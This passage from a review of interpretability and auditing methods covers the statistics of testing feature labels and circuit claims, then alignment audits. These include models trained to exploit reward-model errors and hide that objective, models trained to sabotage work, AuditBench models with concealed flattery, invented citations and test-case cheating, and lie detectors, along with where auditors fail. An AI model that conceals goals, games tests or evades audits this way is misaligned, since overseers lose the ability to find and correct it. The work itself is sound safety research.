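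A held-out sample protects against luck only if researchers don't use it to choose between labels. Nor can a held-out sample correct a misleading score. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and their agent, but they regarded this as gaming the score rather than better labelling. All the new samples here came from the same kind of text, so the results don't show whether the labels hold on other kinds of text.

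### More components or more tests of each?

With a fixed budget, researchers can test many components briefly or a few thoroughly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, considered this choice before comparing how well people understand features in six image models. In a pilot study, people judged 80 neurons from a model called DINOv2, giving an average interpretability score of 0.556. The team then repeatedly resampled the data to see how much this average would vary in a smaller study:

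| Data kept | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| 10 neurons, all judgements | 0.029 |
| 30 neurons, all judgements | 0.014 |
| 60 neurons, all judgements | 0.006 |
| 80 neurons, one image, one judgement | 0.038 |
| 80 neurons, one image, three judgements | 0.028 |
| 80 neurons, ten images, one judgement each | 0.008 |

Colin and colleagues chose to test more units with fewer judgements each. The table alone does not support this choice, since keeping 30 well-tested neurons changed the average less than keeping all 80 with three judgements each. But these changes are calculated relative to the measured average of the 80 neurons, so they don't account for the remaining noise in those neurons' scores or the uncertainty about untested neurons.

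A formula that includes both supports the team's choice. If researchers test n randomly chosen neurons k times each, the standard error of the estimated population average is:

√(B²/n + W²/(nk))

Here B is the standard deviation of true scores between neurons, and W is the standard deviation of repeated tests of the same neuron. If the total number of tests, nk, is fixed, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as n grows. With B = 0.1, W = 0.3 and 300 tests, testing 300 neurons once each gives an error of 0.018, compared with 0.036 for testing ten neurons 30 times each.

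The error in a verdict on one neuron is W/√k after k tests of that neuron, so testing other neurons doesn't reduce it. In this example, the error falls from 0.30 after one test to 0.055 after 30.

The main study's first experiment had 1,677 trials per model, spread over 545 to 1,305 features. These trials are useful for comparing models, but one to three trials per feature is too few for a verdict on any single feature.

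### What a label costs

In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) estimate that labeling and evaluating one feature costs about $0.0235. Evaluating the label uses over six times as many tokens as writing it. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE but has features that can directly affect several later layers.

On one prompt, Llama-3.2-1B has an average of 4,188 active features, counting a feature again at each token where it is active. The table applies the per-feature costs from three of the studies to that prompt and to a dictionary of one million features:

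| Procedure | Per feature | 4,188 features | One million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot label, GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $0.84 | $200 |
| FeatureExplainer, GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | $26 | $6,100 |
| Label and evaluation in PIE | $0.0235 | $98 | $23,500 |
| FeatureExplainer, GPT-5.4 (estimate) | $0.124 | $519 | $124,000 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | $0.39–$1.70 | $1,630–$7,120 | $390,000–$1.7 million |

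These procedures do different amounts of work and use different models, so the table does not show which is the best value. The GPT-5.4 figure is probably too low, because the same estimation method gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, a third of the cost that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured.

Chen and colleagues reduce the cost by first estimating which features affect the answer and labelling only those. Keeping 100 features per prompt costs at most $2.35, but on the task of naming the recipient, 100 features reproduced only about 35% of Llama's preference for the correct name. Keeping 800 reproduced 76% and costs up to $18.80.

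The same features often recur, so researchers can reuse their labels. Keeping 100 features for each of 2,000 prompts required only about 4,400 different labels, which would cost $103. Labelling the full dictionary of 524,288 features would cost about $12,300. Even at Parkhamchuk and Payne's prices, an agent could investigate all 4,400 for $1,700 to $7,500.

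## How many tests does a claim about mechanism need?

A component may fit its label on every input except a rare trigger, which occurs in a fraction p of inputs. The chance of missing the trigger in n randomly drawn inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the trigger occurs once per 1,000 inputs, the chance of missing it is 90% with 100 tests and 37% with 1,000. A 95% chance of finding it requires 2,995 tests. For any small p, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

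By the same formula, if n tests find no exceptions, the 95% upper limit on the frequency of exceptions is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. By this rule, a label that passes 100 random tests could still fail on 3% of inputs. Likewise, the five random texts in Huang and colleagues' example of a half-wrong label are so few that they usually miss the error.

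### Looking where failures are likely

Random sampling is slow here because 999 of every 1,000 tests use inputs without the trigger. An investigator who suspects a particular kind of trigger can test inputs that contain it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes how to do this without distorting the estimate of how often failures occur. The investigator might draw half the inputs in the ordinary way and half from the suspected group, then weight each result by the input's ordinary frequency divided by its frequency under this mixed sampling.

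If the component fails on exactly the suspected inputs, about half the tests reveal a failure, so five tests have a 97% chance of finding at least one. Weighting each failure by about 0.002 brings the estimated failure rate back to one in 1,000. If the suspicion is wrong, only the ordinary half of the tests can reveal the trigger, and the investigator needs about 6,000 tests instead of 3,000.

Some failures are too rare to find by sampling without a very good guess about where to look. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when the true probability is far below 1/n, the average of n samples is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event might be the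 last of three levels, each with a 1% chance given the one before. Estimating the three probabilities takes thousands of samples, whereas seeing the event directly would take about three million.

This requires a score for how close the model is to the event, and a good score can be hard to find. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that an ideal score would already contain the probability researchers are trying to estimate. Learning an approximate score is also difficult, because an event with probability p occurs only about once in every 1/p ordinary runs.

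### The nearest mechanism that would make the claim false

Many claims about components concern a rate, such as "swapping these three attention heads changes the answer more than 90% of the time". *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He et al.) calculates how many trials it takes to certify such a claim.

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the investigator chose the number of trials in advance. Someone who checks the results every 100 trials and stops once they look good has many chances to stop on a lucky result. A certificate avoids this problem, so the investigator can check after every trial. At each check, they take the probability of the data averaged over all possible mechanisms and divide it by the probability of the data under the best-fitting mechanism for which the claim is false. They assert the claim when this ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed probability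 of asserting a false claim.

With α = 0.05, the ratio has to reach 20. If the claim is false, the ratio behaves at best like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays fair games. That gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long they play.

How soon a true claim reaches the mark depends on the information distance, D*. For any mechanism that would make the claim false, one can calculate how strongly an average trial counts against it. The measure is the average logarithm of a ratio, namely the probability of the outcome under the true mechanism divided by its probability under the false one. D* is the value for the false mechanism that is hardest to rule out, assuming that the investigator divides the trials among the available experiments in the best way. He and colleagues prove that any certificate that is sure to establish a true claim needs, on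 average, at least this many trials:

ln(1/α) / D*

Take a circuit that has to succeed more than 90% of the time, and suppose it really succeeds 99% of the time. The nearest false mechanism is one that succeeds exactly 90% of the time. A success is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, times as likely under the true mechanism as under this one, and a failure is 0.01/0.10, or 0.1, times as likely. D* is therefore 0.99 ln 1.1 + 0.01 ln 0.1, which is 0.071. Since ln 20 is 3.0, the claim needs at least 3.0/0.071, or about 42, trials. The number rises quickly as the true rate approaches the threshold:

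| True success rate | D* | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 93% | 0.0055 | 540 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |

Close to the threshold τ, D* is approximately the square of the gap divided by 2τ(1 − τ), so halving the gap quadruples the number of trials. In practice, a certificate takes more trials than the minimum because the investigator doesn't know the true rate in advance. In simulated audits of 1,199 true claims about circuits, the median number of trials was 2.3 times the minimum.

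The inverse-square law also makes it hard to plan one test budget for many claims. Among those 1,199 claims, the 1% that needed the most tests accounted for 54% of the total minimum number of tests. He and colleagues prove that, in a population with some claims arbitrarily close to the threshold, quadrupling the number of tests for each claim can at best roughly halve the share that remains unsettled.

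### When no amount of data helps

If D* is zero, a false mechanism can produce data identical to the true one's, or arbitrarily close to it. The chance of establishing the claim then never rises above α, no matter how many trials are run. This happens when an investigator sees only the inputs and outputs of the two small networks described earlier, one with feedback loops and one without.

Recording part of a network's interior may not be enough either. He and colleagues studied small networks of noisy units, each with a reliability score from 0 (it ignores its inputs) to 1 (it never makes a mistake). In networks with two unrecorded units, the recordings depended only on the product of those units' scores. Scores of 0.8 and 0.4 would produce the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, since both products are 0.32. Longer recordings would not distinguish these possibilities, but setting the value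 of one unrecorded unit would.

### "Some small circuit suffices" and "no smaller one does"

A claim that some set of at most three heads suffices needs only one set that works. If the best set succeeds 99% of the time, showing this still takes at least about 42 trials, however many other sets there are. An investigator who doesn't know which set is best needs more evidence, but the amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Considering 1,471 sets instead of one adds ln 1,471, or 7.3, to the 3.0 units of evidence required.

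He and colleagues reduce the number of tests further by giving more weight to the sets that a search proposes first. The first proposal gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. The number needed then depends on how early the search proposes a good set, even if there are far too many sets to list.

To show that no smaller set suffices, an investigator has to rule out every smaller set, and the minimum number of trials for each one adds to the total. Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the language models that He and colleagues audited, has 336 heads and 56,280 pairs of heads. On a multiple-choice task, it took 160 trials to establish that some set of three heads succeeds more than 90% of the time. Ruling out the single heads took 672 trials, and ruling out the pairs took 112,560. That is only two trials per pair, because most pairs never changed the answer and two failures are enough to exclude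 such a pair at this threshold.

Testing many pairs doesn't require stricter evidence for each one. If it is false that no pair suffices, the investigator can accept the claim only by mistakenly excluding a pair that does. But the number of subsets soon becomes unmanageable. Even for small networks trained to compute logic gates, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) gives only a lower bound on how many circuits reproduce a gate perfectly, because there were too many candidates to check.

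### Ten training runs with different circuits

A claim established for one network may not hold for another that performs equally well. He and colleagues compared ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160m that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The task was to name the recipient, and the prompts came in pairs that differed only in which of two names was repeated. For each set of heads, they copied the outputs at the last word from one prompt to the other, and counted the set as sufficient if the model's answer switched for more than 90% of pairs.

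Five of the ten runs show the range:

| Run | Accuracy on the task | Smallest sufficient set found | Success rate of the best single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2 | 99.1% | 1 head | 99.4% |
| Seed 1 | 98.1% | 2 heads | 86.5% |
| Seed 9 | 96.0% | 2 heads | 88.9% |
| Seed 5 | 98.4% | 3 heads | 23.6% |
| Original | 97.0% | 5 heads | 28.9% |

(Selected runs, from He and colleagues.)

Of the ten runs, two needed only one head, four needed two, and three needed three. The remaining run, the original one, needed at least three, and the smallest set the search found had five. Part of this variation comes from the threshold, since seeds 1 and 9 would also count as one-head circuits at 85% instead of 90%. But the gap between 99.4% and 23.6% for the best single head is much too large for the threshold to explain.

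The circuits also changed during training. In the original run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the final step, 143,000. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set changed size twelve times between the checkpoints the team examined. A certificate for one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

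### Estimates compared with certificates

Researchers usually measure a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and report whether it passes a threshold. He et al. tested this practice on GPT-2 small and five similar models, for which they had calculated the true rates over a fixed set of prompts. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts supported it 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts still supported it 16% of the time. None of 3,600 certificate runs on false claims in these models supported the claim.

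The 38% is unsurprising, since a 90% success rate measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The claims involved are also nearly true, and for many purposes a circuit that succeeds 89.5% of the time is as good as one that succeeds 90%. The errors matter more when the claim is about a circuit's size, because a difference of half a percentage point can determine whether the reported size is two heads or three.

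A larger comparison used 855 false claims about the Pythia runs, some of them false by a wide margin. Estimates from 100 prompts supported these claims 12% of the time, and certificates 0.1%. The search that proposed the sets also estimated their success rates, and those estimates supported 151 of the claims, or 18%. When a search selects a set for its high score, that score is often partly due to luck, as with the best of a hundred candidate labels.

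### Predicting the cost of an audit

These comparisons relied on tables of known answers, which nobody has for a new model. He and his colleagues therefore ran live audits of seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were naming the recipient, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model and task, a search proposed sets of heads and a pilot study estimated their success rates. The team recorded the claims, the candidate sets and the predicted number of trials before starting the certificate, which used newly drawn prompts.

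They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials per claim. The number of trials fell within the predicted range for 196 of the 220 (89%). The ranges were meant to contain 80% of outcomes, so they were slightly too wide. On separate validation prompts, every certified set again exceeded its threshold, though five did so too narrowly to rule out a true rate below it.

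All three failures involved a 98% threshold in the smallest model. After 200,000 trials each, the leading sets had success rates between 98.04% and 98.10%. If the true rate were 98.04%, establishing the claim would take at least about 730,000 trials, even in theory. These claims may well be true, but the rates are too close to the threshold to establish them with 200,000 trials.

The team registered a claim only if one of its sets had passed the threshold in the pilot study, so the success rate of 220 out of 223 doesn't mean that circuit claims are usually right. The 220 certificates took about 340,000 trials in total, but that figure leaves out most of the work, which was 8 million less demanding interventions in the earlier searches and pilot studies.

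### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate applies to the population of prompts from which the investigator drew the trials. For the task of naming the recipient, He and colleagues generated prompts from 12 templates and 149 first names. Their results don't show whether the same heads carry the answer in a news story, and a component's apparent role can change with the text, as it did for the BERT neurons. Even within the sampled population, the guarantee concerns an average, so a circuit that always fails on a trigger found in one prompt per 1,000 can still pass a test with a 99% threshold.

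The claim also depends on the intervention. In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set contained three heads, while Wang and colleagues' circuit for the same task has 26. These results are compatible because "sufficient" means that changing the three heads at the last word is enough to switch the answer, though the model may need many others to produce it. All three belong to the group whose outputs determine which name later heads avoid, so swapping those outputs changes which name the later heads copy.

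Asiaee gives a more general example, in which an investigator tests a simplified model of a network by swapping some of its internal variables between inputs. Swapping each variable with probability 0.1 tests the simplified model under mild changes, and probability 0.5 tests it under much more severe ones. A certificate for the mild changes does not cover the severe ones. Similarly, certificates could not settle which of the settings behind Mahale's conflicting circuits to use, because an analyst has to choose the settings before certifying anything.

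A certificate doesn't establish that a description in words is right. He et al. tested the claim that removing a single direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. Certifying this took only 120 to 200 trials in the five models that normally refused most such requests. These models refused 65% to 91% of the 572 harmful test requests before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. Adding a direction from the same or a nearby layer made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

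Both causal effects are strong, but the team counted a response as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a phrase such as "I cannot". The direction might represent a decision to refuse, a judgement that the request is harmful, or something else that leads to such phrases. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test predictions on which they differ, such as whether the direction is active when a model discusses harm without refusing.

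### Proofs that use an explanation

For a small enough network, researchers can replace sampling with a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model's single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. The team used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each model over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

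The simplest proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding. Shorter proofs use the explanation to cover many inputs at once:

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input, with no explanation | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The model's separate paths for attention and copying | 34 million | 95.3% |
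| Also, how attention grows with the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |

(From Gross and colleagues.)

The second proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, it covers the input 12, 30, 40, 7 by checking simpler inputs such as 12, 12, 40, 7 and 30, 30, 40, 7. Gross and colleagues show that if this kind of model is right on all the related simpler inputs, it must be right on the original. The third proof saves more work by treating all sufficiently small numbers as a group and assuming the worst about them. If the worst case might produce a wrong answer, the proof counts the whole group as wrong, even if the model gets every member right. A model with a guaranteed accuracy of 70% may therefore have a true accuracy of 99.9%.

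Better understanding can improve the guarantee without making the proof longer. Suppose a model's score for the right answer is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number. When the number is small, the first part is 10 and the second is about 0. When it is large, the first is 0 and the second is about 10. The sum is always about 10, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately guarantees only about 0. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on this number can move the second part's average at each value of the number into the first part before taking the worst case, and so guarantee close to 10. Without this step, the average guarantee in the last row of the table would be 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

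The quality of the explanation also mattered. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number being attended to, which is nearly true of all the models but closer to true for some than others. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be higher for models that fitted the assumption better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly uses compact proofs to grade an explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. The third account of the group-multiplication networks did better than the coset account on this kind of test.

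The main obstacle is the part of a network that nobody can explain. If ten unrelated errors can each be as large as 1 in either direction, their sum will typically be around 3 or less, but a proof that cannot rule out the worst case has to allow for 10. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified several weight matrices in their one-layer model, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. In a deeper model, errors can accumulate across more layers.

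Another obstacle was that researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to construct a proof, in principle, from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that represents several layers with one set of features. For whole models, even small ones that write children's stories, the errors were still too large for a useful guarantee. The method gave informative limits only within single layers of neurons.

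Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might do better by estimating typical errors instead of guarding against the worst ones. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, is pursuing a related idea. Its *Competing with sampling* describes the aim as an algorithm that uses an explanation of a network's structure to estimate the network's behaviour at least as well as random sampling would. The explanation could be as large as the network and unintelligible to people. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the center's researchers report estimating the average output of wide networks without running them, more accurately than by sampling. These networks had random weights, so the method has yet to deal with anything a network has learned.

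## How does an auditor's effort affect what hidden behaviour is found?

Nobody knows the right label for most neurons and features, so researchers can count how often a second study changes the first verdict, but not how often either verdict is right. With whole models, researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a particular flaw, keeping the flaw secret from the auditors, and counting how many of them find it. They can then compare detection rates between auditors with different amounts of time, tools and access. These investigations, called alignment audits, look for hidden or undesired goals and behaviours.

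### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an objective concerning reward models in a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote fictional documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained Haiku on these documents, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors.

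The model also exploited the other five errors, although no training example had shown it doing so. It even exploited new errors it read about in a news article in its prompt. These results suggest that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, rather than 47 separate habits. Marks and colleagues also trained it to keep this objective secret when questioned.

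Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. To win, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to the supposed errors and list more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Odd replies, then SAE features | 11 | 31 |
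| 3 | The same, but no SAEs allowed | Leading prompts, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and replies only | No discovery | 14+ | 70+ |

(From Marks and colleagues. For the first three teams, the hours run until they found the fictional documents.)

The team that spent the most hours was the only one to fail, and it identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It seems to have failed because it lacked access to the training data. Team 3 also studied the model only through prompts and replies, but when the replies mentioned reward models, it could search the data for that phrase. About 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the data were the fictional documents, so someone reading texts at random would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding one.

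Team 4 could in principle have won, because the model described all 52 errors when asked directly about the fictional Oxford study that first listed them. But the team had to think to ask about the study, and without the training data they could not rule out simpler explanations, such as developers having trained each odd behaviour directly. The comparison is suggestive at best, since there were only four teams and they differed in size and background.

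### What interpretability contributed

The winning researcher on team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the SAE features that were active on the full stop. They went through almost 200 features before finding one that responded to texts about errors in reward models. They would have found it much sooner if they had looked at the features active on the word "behaviors".

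Marks and colleagues at first thought this showed an SAE revealing knowledge that the model was hiding. They later tried a semantic search, which ranks texts by how close their meaning is to a query. When they used the same sentence as the query, one of the fictional documents ranked 20th. The search used a small separate model, not the one under audit, so it could not have revealed anything hidden inside the audited model. Like the random directions in the BERT study, this control weakens the inference but does not show that it was wrong.

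In other tests, SAEs did better than semantic search. When the researchers used a conversation in which the model had put chocolate in a recipe, the active features still led to the fictional documents, whereas semantic search usually failed on such examples. The researchers also found 83 features that were active more than 90% of the time on the marker that opens the model's turn in a chat. An auditor could read through these fairly quickly, and two of them concerned errors in reward models.

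However, the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these later tests, and a blind auditor might not have thought to run them. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can help audits in principle, but that more blind tests are needed to show how much it helps in practice.

### Many audits or one long one?

AI agents can play the same auditing game repeatedly, starting afresh each time, whereas human auditors know the answer after their first attempt. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the game to an agent with tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability. A single agent won 13% of the time and often stuck to an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

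If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − 0.87ⁿ, or 43% for four runs, 75% for ten and 94% for twenty. The pooled result of 42% is about what four runs would achieve if any success counted. Independence is a reasonable assumption because every agent investigates the same model from the same starting point, and the runs differ only by chance.

But only someone who already knows the answer can apply the rule that any success counts. An auditor with ten reports, one or two of them right, still has to recognise which. If ten runs produce at least one correct report 75% of the time, and the auditor picks it out in 56% of those cases, the overall success rate is 42%. Voting would not solve the problem. If 13% of the agents name the right objective and 30% make the same mistake, the vote would select the mistake. Pooling, however, can combine clues from several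 failed runs, which simple repetition cannot do.

Agents can fixate on an early idea, which is a reason to prefer new runs to longer ones. An agent that has settled on a wrong hypothesis may spend extra time testing it, while a new agent has another chance to start with a better one. Both success rates may be higher than the agent would achieve on other models, because Anthropic used this game to develop the agent as well as to test it.

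In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of how correct findings can be lost when they are pooled. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and used two harmless models for comparison. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations, scored them and wrote a report on each model. A human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

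The automated reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the evidence against the other two, but it was lost when the system combined thousands of them. For instance, if 1% of conversations show sabotage and score 10, while the rest average 2, the overall average is only 2.08. The human found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

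This test was easier because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, but harder because even the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If the harmless models had misbehaved as little as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the automated auditor would have caught all three saboteurs by itself.

### Fourteen behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

A single planted objective shows little about which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. The 14 behaviours they planted include flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into the model in two ways, using either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained each model not to admit to the behaviour, using either a milder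 or a stronger method.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the stronger method of training against admissions made models admit to their behaviour less often. The rate fell from about 51% of tests to about 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% for those trained on demonstrations.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The team ran it 16 times for each combination of model and set-up, or 11,648 times in all.

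| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues plain text outside the chat format | 34.5–35.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling: the auditor writes the start of the model's reply | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a second model generating varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
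| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

(Selected tools, from Sheshadri and colleagues.)

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. On their own, they added nothing to ordinary chat. They helped only when a second model supplied many different prompts, so the gain came from using the tools more widely.

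How the researchers had trained the models affected the agent's success about as much as the tools did. Averaged over all set-ups, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder concealment method, and 22.2% of the time on those trained on demonstrations with the stronger one. Text completion with generated prompts reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents, but averaged only about 31% on the other two. The difference is unsurprising, because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to write more of them.

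Tools that read or change activations, such as SAEs and steering, raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

For some behaviours, however, the right tool was worth many repeated audits. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On the version in the easiest group, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with an SAE and 15 with generated prefills. At those rates, a 95% chance of at least one success would take 47 runs with chat, five with the SAE and two with the prefills. (These numbers are rough, since one success in 16 is compatible with a true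 rate anywhere from 0.2% to 30%.)

Another set of models gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped find this. When the agent had the model write user messages, some of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

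The scoring is generous because a real auditor cannot submit ten guesses and have someone confirm the right one. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

### Evidence that did not lead to the answer

Several tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

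In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without generated prompts, the agent never tried it. When prefilling, it often started the model's reply with words the model would probably have written anyway.

Some tools also distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents with only chat, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from the reports. This helped the agent identify models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, raising its successes from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Steering models towards honesty caused a different problem, because they often admitted to faults they did not have.

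In other cases, the agent saw the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The active SAE features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model became more and more cheerful during a conversation. Petri's reports described this change directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

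A tool can therefore pass a test of whether its output contains the answer and still be of little use in an audit. The agent was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow with more capable agents.

### Trading access for data and computing power

The teams and tools in these studies differed in several ways at once. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied three resources separately: access (how much of the model's interior the auditor could see), data (the number of queries or replies), and compute (the size of the detector, a small neural network trained to do the audit).

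One task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and misjudged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The detector received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

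| What the detector could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

(Averages from Goyal and colleagues; the first figure follows from the reported gain of about 0.17.)

Seeing the activations of one layer helped slightly more than having 30 times as many transcripts, and the best result needed both. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The relative benefit of activations and transcripts varied between models. For Mistral, more transcripts could make up for not seeing activations.

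When the target is rare, most alarms can still be false, as in the example of the lizard pictures. If the scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 could catch 90% of lies while flagging 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, about 98% of the flagged replies would be honest.

The detectors also did much worse on new kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but 0.67 on others, such as denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose. For detectors that used hidden layers, more training transcripts usually made performance on new lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have partly learned to detect signs of the instruction to deceive, which may be absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor who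 tested only on familiar lies would have concluded that more data kept helping.

In fairness audits, the auditor instead estimated the gap between a small classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the detector was large enough, but more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between average outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

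In a third task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no predictions could not detect this better than chance, no matter how many queries they made or how large a detector they used. Seeing the classifier's numerical score and hidden layers raised the AUROC. So the resource that limits an audit depends on the question, and some claims cannot be settled with any amount of behavioural data.

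### Are planted behaviours like natural ones?

A detection rate for planted behaviours applies to real audits only if natural behaviours are about as hard to find. There are reasons to think the rate could be either too high or too low for real audits.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find because they leave clearer traces. In the game with four teams, the training data stated the key facts outright, and all three successful teams found those documents. An objective that arises naturally might come from many weak influences, with no single document to find. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that training on a narrow topic changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. Auditors in a game also usually know that there is something to find.

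Planted behaviours may also be harder to find than natural flaws, because researchers trained most of these models to conceal them, and natural flaws are not necessarily concealed. The scoring can be too strict, because an agent gets no credit for finding a real quirk of Llama that nobody planted.

Audits of real models can show that a method finds natural behaviours, but not how many it misses. Anthropic's agent for broad testing found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also found some notable natural behaviours in Claude 4, including what Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Nobody has a complete list of Claude 4's behaviours, so we don't know what proportion of them the agent found.

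Comparisons between tools are somewhat safer than absolute rates, because both tools are tested on the same artificial models. But even the ranking can change with the training method, as it did in AuditBench, so a tool that is better at finding one kind of planted behaviour may not be better at finding natural ones.

### When the model suspects a test

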